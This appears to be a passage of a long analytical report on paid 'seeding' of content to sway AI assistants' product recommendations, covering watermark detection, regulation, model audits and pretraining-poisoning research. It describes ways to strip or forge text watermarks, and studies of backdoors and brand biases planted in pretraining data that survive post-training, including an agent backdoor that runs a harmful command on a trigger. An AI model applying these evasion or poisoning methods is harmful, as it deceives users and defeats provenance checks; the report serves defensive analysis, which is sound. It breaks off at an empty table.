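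Only someone with the provider's key can run the test. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, the media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some companies that must check their own output. A rival developer cleaning a corpus may not qualify. But Anthropic can search its own crawls for text written by Claude, and Google can do the same for Gemini. The large developers could also agree to test each other's pages without handing over their keys.

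Outsiders can hardly confirm that a model watermarks its text, so for now developers have to rely on what providers tell them. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran a published test in ten configurations on a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked, and none detected a watermark. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the model refused some versions of the prompt much more often than others, which made the result inconclusive under the study's rules.

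### Short passages, rewriting and forgery

OpenAI has published detection rates for its own watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. It did much worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. textGrain limits the strength of its signal to keep the model's output varied, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this makes detection harder.

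Modest editing can greatly weaken the watermark signal in the green-list test. Suppose a seller replaces a random quarter of the tokens, and each green list depends only on the preceding token. A token then keeps its bias towards green only if both it and its predecessor are unchanged, which happens 0.75² = 56% of the time. In the purifier example, z falls from 5.7 to about 3.2, below the threshold. If each list depends on the four preceding tokens, only 24% of the bias remains and z falls to 1.3.

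Longer text can make up for some of this. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, the test could still detect marked text that people had thoroughly paraphrased, but it needed 800 tokens on average at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Paraphrasers tend to leave some of the original phrases intact, so a longer text gives the test more evidence. A long product ranking could reach 800 tokens, but forum comments are almost never that long.

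But sellers don't have to paraphrase by hand. Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal led to this family of methods, and in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* he lists easy ways to remove a mark. They include translating the text into French and back, asking for emojis between the words and then deleting them, and having an open model paraphrase the output. An agency that already rewrites articles in bulk could add any of these steps for very little money. It has no reason to do so until developers start excluding marked pages, so the test would probably work best on articles that sellers published before then.

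Forgery is also cheap. Search Engine Journal reports that researchers at ETH Zurich queried watermarked models and learned to remove or imitate their marks for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. This is a serious problem for anyone using a watermark to prove who wrote something, but it matters less for a corpus, because a seller who wants marked text can ask a chatbot for it. For example, a seller could post marked comments under a rival's product page, hoping that developers would drop the whole page. Testing the comments separately from the rest of the page would prevent this.

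### Who marks text in late 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how providers can comply. About 190 organisations have voluntarily signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code accepts watermarking as one way to mark text and commits signatories to providing detection. It makes an exception for very short texts. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, puts the threshold at 200 tokens, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. That would exclude most comments a seller might post on other people's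 sites.

| Provider | Watermark | Text that carries it | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Output of all models on its published list, worldwide | Eligible organisations and some business customers |
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, from a rollout announced in October; elsewhere only if an API customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

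These differences give sellers several ways to avoid watermarks. An agency outside the EU can use ChatGPT without a watermark, and one that generates articles through OpenAI's API (its interface for software) can leave watermarking off. Anthropic marks API output too, but warns that the mark may be unreliable in text from some of its older models when a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

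Detection is lagging behind marking. On the day the transition period ended, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) quoted Aaronson as "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

### Open models and partial coverage

Anyone can download the weights (the learned parameters) of an open model and run it on their own machines. SynthID-Text and green lists work in the software that draws each token, not in the weights, so a seller who runs the model can leave the watermark out. Researchers have trained models to produce watermarked text without that software, but a seller could choose a model without a built-in watermark.

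Open models complicate watermark detection even when everybody obeys the law. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, each with its own watermark key. Someone checking a text would have to query a hundred detectors, and the false alarms would accumulate. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, independently of the others, an unmarked text has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. If each wrongly flags only 3 in 100,000, the chance falls to 0.3%, but stricter tests miss more marked text.

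A rough calculation shows how much seeded text a watermark filter might remove. The share removed, r, is the product of four fractions:

r = a × m × k × d.

Suppose AI models write 90% of seeded text (a = 0.9), 40% of that comes from models that mark their output (m = 0.4), the developer can test for half of those marks (k = 0.5), and 60% of the marked articles are long and intact enough to detect (d = 0.6). Then r is about 0.11, and sellers need only 1.12 times as many attempts as before. If developers shared access to all their detectors, k would rise to 1 and the multiplier to 1.28. If sellers then switched to unmarked models, so that m fell to 0.1, the multiplier would drop to 1.06. These fractions are invented, but m, which sellers control, is likely to remain the largest gap.

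Watermarks also don't help with most of the text already in web archives. Olmo 3's crawls stop at the end of 2024, when Google had only just begun to watermark Gemini's output on a large scale.

### Traces in a trained model

A model trained on watermarked text can pick up a slight preference for the tokens that the watermark's key favours. Sander and colleagues called this effect "radioactivity" in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They showed that someone with the key could tell with high confidence whether a developer had fine-tuned a model on another model's watermarked output. Without a watermark, such fine-tuning was difficult to detect in realistic conditions.

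To run the test, an investigator prompts the suspect model and counts the green-list tokens in its output, much as in an ordinary watermark test. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) estimates that this takes about 1,000 queries when the model's weights are secret. An investigator with access to the weights and the suspect text can use a more sensitive method. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes feeding the text to the model and recording its most likely next token at each position. If the model learned from the marked text, these predictions will be on the green list more often than chance would predict.

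Watermarking could help supply the missing evidence on pretraining. A research group could use its own key to watermark articles about an invented product, publish them, and later test new open models for traces of the watermark. Finding a trace would show that the articles had reached the model through training rather than search, but not that the model had come to favour the product.

The trace would probably be too faint to detect unless the group published a great deal. Its strength depends partly on the share of marked text in the training data, and Sander and colleagues demonstrated the effect in fine-tuning, where that share can be large. In pretraining, 250 articles of 500 tokens each would make up about two in every hundred million tokens of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. A developer that paraphrases web pages before training would weaken the trace further. *TextSeal* (2026) tests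 for traces of SynthID and other marks in models trained on a larger model's mathematical reasoning, which is closer to the obvious use of catching a company that copies a rival's model.

### Classifiers for AI-written text

A classifier can detect AI writing without a watermark key. Its developers train it on examples of human and AI writing, and it learns to tell them apart by style. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives Pangram as an example and mentions frequent use of the word "quietly" as one of the signs classifiers can use. The method works on text from any model, including open ones, and on pages published before watermarking began.

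Classifiers have a poor record, however. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy, as ACS recounts, and researchers have since fooled several others by having a model paraphrase the text. The z-score gives at least an approximate false-alarm rate in advance. A classifier has no equivalent, so its error rate has to be estimated from test data and may change when a new model or an unfamiliar kind of writing appears.

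For commercial seeding, a classifier trained to detect promotion would be more useful than one trained to detect AI authorship. Its training examples could be articles from exposed networks, such as those Tang and colleagues collected, and honest reviews of similar products. Olmo 3's pipeline already runs classifiers on its web pages, so adding another would not require a new kind of system. The hard part is finding honest reviews that closely resemble the paid ones. Without them, the classifier may learn to reject any page that praises a product.

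### One claim on many sites

A thousand paid articles rarely look ordinary together, even if each one might on its own. Deduplication catches copies with the same wording, but sellers can reword each copy. To find rewordings, a developer can use software that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, "the best purifier for small rooms" and "no other purifier suits a small flat so well" would get similar lists.

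Checking every pair among ten billion pages would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ comparisons, so the pipeline would first group pages by the brands they mention and compare only within each group. It could then look for claims that appear on many new accounts within a few days. A product launch also produces a burst of similar articles, but honest reviewers usually disagree on some points.

Instead of deleting the whole group, the developer could cap the number of articles that recommend one product for the same reason. With a cap of 20, the bicycle brand's 1,185 articles would shrink to 20 if they all made one claim. With a cap, unlike a filter that removes a fixed share of attempts, a seller who reaches the limit gains nothing by publishing more of the same. The seller would need new claims, and the bicycle campaign changed its message within days when it dropped its rankings.

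Grouping by claim also helps with text that has spread beyond its source. For example, a search for Yesilyurt's invented figures would find the reputable sites that repeat them, and the crawl dates might indicate the original site. There seems to be no published trial on a full pretraining corpus, so it is unknown how many honest claims such a system would suppress.

### Ten billion pages

Even an accurate test makes many mistakes when its target is rare. Suppose a corpus has ten billion pages, of which 0.1%, or ten million, are seeded. The table compares three filters using invented error rates. For the watermark test, we assume that half of the seeded pages and 500 million honest ones carry a watermark, and that the test detects watermarks without error.

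| Filter | Seeded pages flagged | Honest pages flagged | Seeded share of flagged pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion classifier: catches 80%, flags 1% of honest pages | 8 million | 99.9 million | 7% |
| Stricter setting: catches 30%, flags 0.003% of honest pages | 3 million | 0.3 million | 91% |
| Perfect watermark test | 5 million | 500 million | 1% |

About 93% of the pages flagged by the first classifier are not seeded. That is too many to justify accusing anyone or blacklisting an account. It may be tolerable for cleaning a corpus, since dropping every flagged page removes about 1% of the text and cuts the seeded share from 0.1% to 0.02%. The stricter setting is better for choosing which accounts to investigate.

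The watermark filter identifies AI-written text perfectly, but it removes nearly five times as much text as the first classifier and leaves in more of the seeded pages.

### AI-written is not the same as commercial

The main objection to this approach is that plenty of honest people write with AI, and a watermark shows only that a model helped produce the text. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark can appear on text the model only proofread. Anthropic replies that light corrections often leave too little for the detector to find, but it confirms that translations carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word. A filter that rejects watermarked text would therefore exclude a small manufacturer's accurate product page if Claude translated it into English, but keep a misleading page that a rival paid a native speaker to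 write.

Advocates answer that they would use detection as one signal among several, combined using the odds form of Bayes' rule. In the ten-billion-page example, the odds that a random page is seeded are 1 to 999. A mark is about ten times as common on seeded pages as on honest ones (50% against 5%), so a marked page has about a 1% chance of being seeded. The first promotion classifier flags seeded pages 80 times as often as honest ones, so if it also flags the marked page, the chance rises to 44%. If the account is also new, and new accounts are five times as common among seeded pages, the chance rises to 80%.

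The same method can catch promotion written by people. The lack of a watermark roughly halves the odds that an article was seeded. But the chance is about 81%, slightly higher than for the watermarked page, if the classifier flags the article, the account is new, and the claim belongs to a sudden burst of a kind 20 times as common among seeded pages as among others.

This arithmetic treats the signals as independent, which they are not. AI-written text may trigger a promotion classifier because of its style, so adding the classifier's result to the watermark's would partly count the same evidence twice. A developer could correct for this by measuring how often the signals occur together on pages that investigators have already identified as seeded.

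The reply is convincing for large campaigns, which have to repeat themselves across many accounts, but much weaker for a single article by a skilled writer in a respected magazine. That article has no watermark, no suspicious account and no burst of similar claims around it, so a classifier can judge it only by its tone.

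## The case for acting on sellers and answers instead of the corpus

Opponents of starting with the corpus would punish deceptive sellers, clean up the content that assistants retrieve, and test finished models for preferences that appear to result from paid content. A regulator can order a marketing agency to produce the contract for a paid ranking in a respected magazine, whereas filtering the corpus can't reveal who paid for it.

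Proponents' best evidence is that seeding worked through retrieval in every case investigators could trace, including the Apollo-9 wristband. Lian Yunbo told Beijing Youth Daily that GEO works less by changing the model than by doctoring the material it consults. Cleaning up that material improves answers immediately, while a corpus filter helps only the next model.

When a filter flags a page, it is also more likely to be correct if the page was retrieved, because seeded pages are more common among retrieved pages than in a corpus. The Chinese network's accounts wrote 4.5% of the retrievable pages that assistants cited in its product categories, while the ten-billion-page example assumed that 0.1% of a corpus was seeded. At 4.5%, the first promotion classifier from that example would be correct for 79% of the pages it flagged, instead of 7%. An assistant can also run the filter only for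 questions about products.

### Fines in Beijing and Shenzhen

Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* that China's national market regulator promised action the day after the March broadcast. The regulator could act under existing law. According to *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, published by GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, the Advertising Law bans false claims and requires advertising to be identifiable, and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers fabricated reputations. The lawyers expect more rules to follow, because an exposé of digital advertising on the same programme a decade earlier led to several years of enforcement campaigns.

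In June 2026, the regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined Baifu, a GEO firm, 50,000 yuan (about $7,250). National Business Daily's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026) reports that officers found six fake award plaques, which had cost 2,400 yuan, in the firm's lobby. Baifu had also published an invented 49% market share and a score of 99.6, adapted from a competitor's advertising, to improve its own standing in AI answers. Its contracts promised clients a place in the top three or top five. Staff used AI assistants to write clients' articles and sent them to media brokers without checking whether the articles were true.

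The Shenzhen regulator fined another small firm the same amount, as IT Home's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reported in October. The firm had tested AI models to learn which content they favored, then invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator treated this as false publicity under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and the rules for online competition.

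Chen and Zhu (2026), two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that a regulator can act against a false rating without showing that an AI cited it or that a buyer believed it. Proving that a seller disrupted an AI service is harder, and they warn that a wrong citation alone may not qualify. They consider honest GEO lawful even when a company repeats its message many times. The hardest case is a campaign whose articles are each roughly true but together give a one-sided picture.

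These fines are too small to deter much. The vendors Caixin covered charge a single client about as much every quarter. Baifu apologised, but added that the matter concerned only its own publicity and would not affect its work for clients. If a firm earns an extra 500,000 yuan a year by deceiving and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed 5 million yuan to make deception unprofitable on average.

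In April the national regulator announced a wider six-month campaign on online advertising, including AI-generated advertisements. Liu Hui, one of its officials, said in November that authorities had handled 22,800 illegal online advertising cases in the first three quarters and imposed more than 100 million yuan in penalties, according to Cover News. The count covers all online advertising, so it doesn't show how many GEO sellers were punished. Liu promised short, quickly issued compliance guides, but the ones named concern outdoor, vulgar and livestream advertising.

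In September, the China Advertising Association of Commerce published five voluntary industry standards drafted by 41 organisations, including the question-and-answer site Zhihu. According to Securities Times's *GEO服务告别“无标可依” 行业首份团体标准公布*, they prohibit hidden text, fake endorsements and prompt injection (planting instructions for a model in a page). They also grade sources by trustworthiness, require human review of all financial and medical content, and set minimum sample sizes for measuring a brand's visibility. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) recommends that Western marketers borrow some of these ideas. The standards could help honest clients reject a bad contract, but a seller who ignores them faces no penalty unless the conduct also breaks the law.

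### American and European law

US law already covers much of the same conduct. The Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews, in force since October 2024, bans reviews, including AI-written ones, by people who don't exist or never used the product. It also forbids a company to present a review site it controls as independent, which would cover the purifier ranking if the purifier's maker secretly ran the site. The commission can seek more than $50,000 for each knowing violation, about seven times the Beijing fine, and a campaign could involve hundreds of violations. Its endorsement guides also call for disclosing any payment that would affect how readers judge an opinion.

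The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans fake consumer reviews and paid editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear. It lists both as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority need not prove that a particular buyer was misled. A magazine article that the purifier's maker secretly paid for closely fits the second ban. The directive also requires search services to disclose payments for higher ranking, but that rule fits GEO poorly because the seller pays an agency rather than the assistant's operator.

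Neither the US rule nor the directive mentions text written for AI models, so a seller might argue that an article with nine followers was not addressed to consumers. The obvious reply is that the seller meant the article to reach consumers through an AI assistant, but a court would have to accept that.

Courts can also pressure the companies that provide the answers. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) discusses a ruling that held Google responsible for claims in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Manic expects answer services to become more cautious and stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. That would make seeding harder, but it could also hurt small manufacturers that few independent sites describe.

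### Search engines, forums and DeepSeek

Platforms can act faster than regulators, and they don't have to prove a violation in court. Google's spam policies already cover AI answers, but *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why such rules are hard to enforce at the source. A penalty in ordinary search may also leave other companies' assistants unaffected, as happened with Yesilyurt's site. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (Gu Nian, 2026) cites research in which nearly 30% of the domains behind AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results.

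Forum moderators can ban a topic altogether, as the moderators of r/biohackers did. This stops sellers but also blocks honest discussion. The Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu has begun its own enforcement against AI-driven misinformation, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026).

AI companies can also refuse to write seeded articles. Anthropic's updated usage policy names the seeding of search and AI answer sources with misleading content, as Southern (2026) reports in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. A provider might notice an account that requests hundreds of rankings with the same winner. An agency that loses access can switch to an open model, so the policy mostly affects sellers who want the convenience of a commercial service.

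When the Chinese developer DeepSeek opened its search service to outside software developers on 17 October 2026, it said that the service filters out search-engine cheating, GEO manipulation and low-quality AI text. Xun Kong (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, argues that AI companies have good reason to do this, because users who get disguised advertising will stop trusting the recommendations. But Xun cautions that announcing a filter doesn't mean it can recognise every manipulation. DeepSeek's assistant had already cited none of the planted articles in the Fudan experiments, so a fair test would compare its answers before and after the change.

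### Auditing a model for bought preferences

A search filter can't remove a preference that a model learned in training. To find one, a developer can ask the model many matched questions and see whether a brand name changes its choice.

Gu Nian points out that the same question can get a different answer when the model, wording or account changes. A single suspicious recommendation therefore proves little. Chen and Zhu recommend repeated tests over time, both to gather evidence against sellers and to check whether a correction has worked.

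Suppose an auditor writes 400 questions about choosing an air purifier. Each describes two purifiers that are not yet on sale, so that the assistant can't look up their specifications. For example, Brand A's might be quieter and Brand B's cheaper. The auditor swaps the brand names in half of the questions and varies which brand comes first. An assistant that judged only the descriptions would choose Brand A about 50% of the time.

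With n independent questions, chance alone would keep the result within about

1/√n

of 50% in 95% of audits. That is 5 percentage points for 400 questions. Detecting a preference of 2 points would take about 2,500. The questions need to differ in substance, since asking one question 400 times mostly measures the model's response to that question.

The auditor runs the test on two releases of the model, with search on and off. The figures are invented.

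| Release | Brand A chosen, search off | Brand A chosen, search on |
|---|---|---|
| January | 52% | 66% |
| July | 65% | 67% |

In January, the model has no clear preference of its own, so the 66% must come mostly from the pages it retrieves. The developer should look for seeded pages in the search results. By July, the model favours Brand A even without searching. The standard error of the change is

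√(0.52 × 0.48/400 + 0.65 × 0.35/400) = 0.035,

so the rise of 13 points is nearly four times what chance would typically produce. An auditor who tested only with search on would have seen a rise of one point and missed it.

A developer that audits 10,000 brands this way needs a strict threshold. If it investigates every rise of more than two standard errors, chance alone will produce about 230 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 3.5 standard errors cuts that to about two.

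The rise may still have a legitimate cause. Brand A could have won several independent tests between the two training cut-offs, and a good reputation is a fair reason to prefer a name when the descriptions are equal. The auditor can compare Brand A's rise with that of similar brands that have no known link to GEO agencies. If those brands rose by 4 points on average, 9 points of Brand A's rise remain unexplained. The developer can then search the corpus for articles about Brand A and train small models with and without them. The signed index described earlier would make that search much easier, so people who prefer audits still have a use for corpus records.

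If the articles are the cause, the developer can add post-training examples that compare purifiers by the buyer's needs rather than by brand. Post-training weakened such preferences in Graf and colleagues' small models. The developer should still repeat the audit with new questions, because the model may have learned only to answer the old ones neutrally.

### Sellers abroad, hidden payments and late discovery

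Chaoyang's inspectors could visit Baifu in person, but not an agency in another country that posts through freelancers. However, the brand that hired the agency usually has to sell its products where the buyers are. Chen and Zhu would place the main responsibility on a client that orders or knowingly tolerates false ratings, and would also hold an agency liable if it invented the data itself. Pursuing clients works less well against smears, because the text doesn't name the company that paid for it. A company might also buy obviously fake praise for a rival to get the rival fined, so regulators would need evidence of who paid.

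Regulators can obtain evidence that filters cannot. Inspectors investigating Baifu obtained payment records and learned what its contracts promised, neither of which appears in an article's text. Chen and Zhu propose requiring clients and agencies to keep records of what they wrote and where and when they published it. A dishonest firm may destroy these records, but their absence could give a regulator reason to investigate.

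The objection that discovery comes too late is harder to answer. More than two months passed between the March broadcast and the inspection of Baifu, and a crawler could have collected Baifu's articles at any time before the inspection. Chen and Zhu note that reposts and cached copies can keep spreading a false claim after the seller deletes the original. Auditing a model before release would catch some preferences, but only for brands and products that somebody thought to test. The audit is most likely to miss sellers in small niches, where a few articles face little competition.

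If post-training doesn't remove enough of a preference, the developer would have to retrain the model without the seeded articles. Few developers would repeat a large pretraining run to correct a bias about air purifiers. They could instead have the assistant search before it recommends any product and give the retrieved evidence more weight than what it learned in training. But the model would still write the search queries and might add a favoured brand to them, as ChatGPT seemed to do in the small July sample. The developer could require the first query to name only the type of product, then audit whether the final recommendations still favour Brand A.

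## How much seeded text reaches a model, and how long its effect lasts

Protecting a corpus is worth the cost only if enough seeded text gets into it to influence the model after post-training. Nobody has measured this for a real campaign, but researchers have simulated comments on crawled pages and trained small models on text they planted. Their results suggest that a comment has a small but exploitable chance of entering a corpus, and that a few hundred thousand tokens of one-sided comparisons can bias a small model towards a brand. Post-training removed most of the bias in some experiments and little of it in others. The biggest unknown is whether the amount of text a seller needs grows with the size of the corpus.

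### The odds for a single comment

Graf and colleagues' method, HalfLife, multiplies the chance that a page has comments, the chance that a planted comment survives text extraction, and the chance that the page then passes the filters.

They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting on real websites, they replaced existing comments in the stored copies with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. After extraction, 71.9% of the planted comments were still in the text. Rules on length, repetition and symbols then passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, or 5.5% overall. The inclusion probability is therefore

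0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%.

These filters assess whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the researchers do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with seeded comments. The filters gave almost no protection against promotion itself.

The 0.13% applies to a page picked at random, and most pages have no comments. A posted comment has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of entering the corpus. To get 250 comments into the corpus, a seller would have to visit about 190,000 random pages but post only about 6,300 comments. At a dollar a post, that is roughly $6,300, far below the $270,000 in the earlier illustration, which assumed a charge for every attempt. A seller who posts only where no account is needed would have to visit more than 800,000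 pages but post the same number of comments.

The real odds are probably lower, because the simulation assumes that no site blocks automated posting and that moderators remove no comments. It also covers only one set of filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for paid articles, the main documented form of commercial seeding. About 15% of crawled documents pass Olmo 3's basic filters, before any quality scoring, so an article may have somewhat better odds than a comment.

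### Advertisements and paraphrased text

Advertisements stay out of the corpus even when a crawler runs the scripts that load them. Common Crawl doesn't run these scripts, so it stores advertising slots empty. Graf and colleagues reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run them and examined 40,746 advertising slots. About 76% held a frame from another server, and the browser keeps such a frame's contents separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it written by advertisers. Two-thirds was Google's automatic topic suggestions, and the rest was stray program code.

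Paraphrasing text before training is a good defence against many backdoors but a poor one against promotion, because a faithful paraphrase preserves what the text claims. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its prompt. In Graf and colleagues' paraphrasing test, about two-thirds of brand claims survived, but the trigger for one backdoor survived in only 6.7% of documents, and strings of random characters survived in 1.2%.

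### Brand preferences in small models

To find out whether such comments change a model, Graf and colleagues chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one name for reasons such as comfort or cost. They used 40 of these as seeded text and kept the other 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter, at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%.

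The test compared the probabilities a model assigned to a favourable answer and to the same answer with the names swapped. Without seeding, the pretrained models assigned the higher probability to the answer favouring the chosen brand 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points seeding added to this rate, before and after post-training on clean example conversations.

| Parameters | 0.001% seeded | 0.01% seeded | 0.1% seeded |
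|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0, then +1.8 | +9.5, then +5.5 | +18.6, then +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7, then +3.1 | +16.0, then +5.3 | +20.1, then +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5, then +4.2 | +15.1, then +2.9 | +19.6, then +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1, then +1.5 | +17.6, then +2.7 | +20.7, then +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2, then +2.3 | +18.7, then +3.3 | +19.0, then +2.6 |

At the lowest seeding rate, the largest pretrained model preferred the seeded brand 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Post-training cut the difference to 2.3 percentage points. At the highest rate, which used a hundred times as much seeded text, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after post-training and the largest kept less than 15%. The largest model therefore ended up with almost the same small preference at both rates.

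The figures in the table come from passages laid out as conversations between a user and an assistant. Sellers' comments look more like the passages without speaker labels, which Graf and colleagues tested at the 0.1% rate. These unlabelled passages shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before post-training and by −0.3 points afterwards.

This is encouraging for developers, but the test had only 20 held-out questions per pair of brands, so a difference of two or three points may be noise. The post-training used only example conversations and left out the further stages that commercial developers add. The score compares two prepared answers, and a model whose probabilities shift by a few points may still name the same brands when it writes its own answers. The seeded text was also very repetitive. At roughly 50 tokens a passage, the largest model was trained on each of the 40 texts about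 260 times at the lowest rate and 26,000 times at the highest.

### What lasts through post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) provided the first evidence that pretraining poisoning can outlast post-training. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

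Three of the four effects persisted. Two were backdoors that made the model produce gibberish or repeat its confidential instructions. The third needed no trigger and made the models prefer certain products, or believe certain false comparisons, whoever asked. The fourth, a backdoor meant to defeat safety training, did not persist. The gibberish backdoor still worked when only 0.001% of tokens were planted, but the researchers did not try lower rates for product preferences.

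Each comparison in the product test may have had much less seeded text than the 0.1% suggests. The test covered 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons. The paper appears to describe a single set of models for all 100. If so, each comparison had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. That is twice the amount used for Graf and colleagues' largest model at their lowest rate, yet Zhang and colleagues found a consistent preference for the seeded names after both stages. The models' sizes, their training data and the tests differed, so it is hard to say why the effect nearly vanished in Graf and colleagues' study but remained in Zhang and colleagues'.

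In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues found that the effect of planted text grew with model size. They trained models to act as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The planted text made up 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens and taught the models to run a harmful command when they met a trigger. Post-training included supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. Afterwards, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts containing the more effective of two triggers. The rate was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion.

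The effect fell steeply with less planted text. With the weaker trigger, the effect in the largest model fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. It was even lower (0.8%) at a poison rate of 0.01%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise because they trained only one model at each of these rates.

One explanation for the difference from Graf and colleagues' results is that clean post-training rarely includes the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor. A brand preference affects ordinary questions, which post-training covers constantly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that made models switch from English to German. They then fine-tuned one of these models on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared.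 Those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly. A developer could do the same for a brand preference, but would have to find it first.

Broad leanings also seem hard to train away. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) finds that cognitive biases in language models come mainly from pretraining. Models overwhelmingly kept these biases when the researchers swapped the instruction data used in fine-tuning. A preference for one brand is narrower than a cognitive bias, so this is only indirect evidence that such a preference would survive fine-tuning.

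Brand recommendations can change substantially after pretraining. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 product and service categories. In 26 categories, the brand models most often recommended differed from the one they most often named. For example, they named Nike as a running shoe brand but recommended Brooks. In three open training pipelines, pretraining had already associated the recommended brands with advice, and supervised fine-tuning mostly did not change the choice. DPO then raised the recommended brand's share by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the preference data contained almost no brands.

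A seeded preference therefore has to last through a training stage that changes recommendations for unrelated reasons, and those changes could help or hurt the seller. DPO tended to favour brands that were less obvious choices for the pretrained model, which might help a small brand if seeding had already made it a plausible candidate. Parikh suspects that the brand preferences DPO introduces come from the models that judge which answers are better. In one pipeline, DPO moved choices by 8 points towards the brands that the judge model recommends. A judge model that had picked up a seeded preference might pass it on to models trained by other developers.

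Parikh also gave Claude Opus 5.5 web search and asked it for recommendations in all 42 categories, but it never searched. Although the questions were short, this suggests that what a model learned in training can determine its recommendations even when it can search the web.

### The number of passages or their share

Souly and colleagues provide the main evidence that a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in a typical run of the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so cutting their share about twentyfold made little difference.

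The estimate of 190,000 attempts is based on this figure and on the assumption that a comment has as much effect as one of Souly and colleagues' documents. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment has about 50. If the total amount of text matters, the seller needs 420,000 tokens, which means 8,400 comments in the corpus and about 6.5 million attempts. Souly and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how many training updates include planted text, in which case the lower estimate may be closer.

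The lowest poison rate in the brand experiment was 0.001%. For the largest model, which trained on 52 billion tokens, that is 520,000 tokens. This amounts to 10,400 comments, or about 8 million attempts. The two experiments used nearly the same amount of planted text, so at this scale it hardly matters whether we measure it as an amount or as a share of the corpus. The choice matters for a larger corpus, as the table shows for one the size of Olmo 3's.

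| What has to stay constant | 52 billion tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
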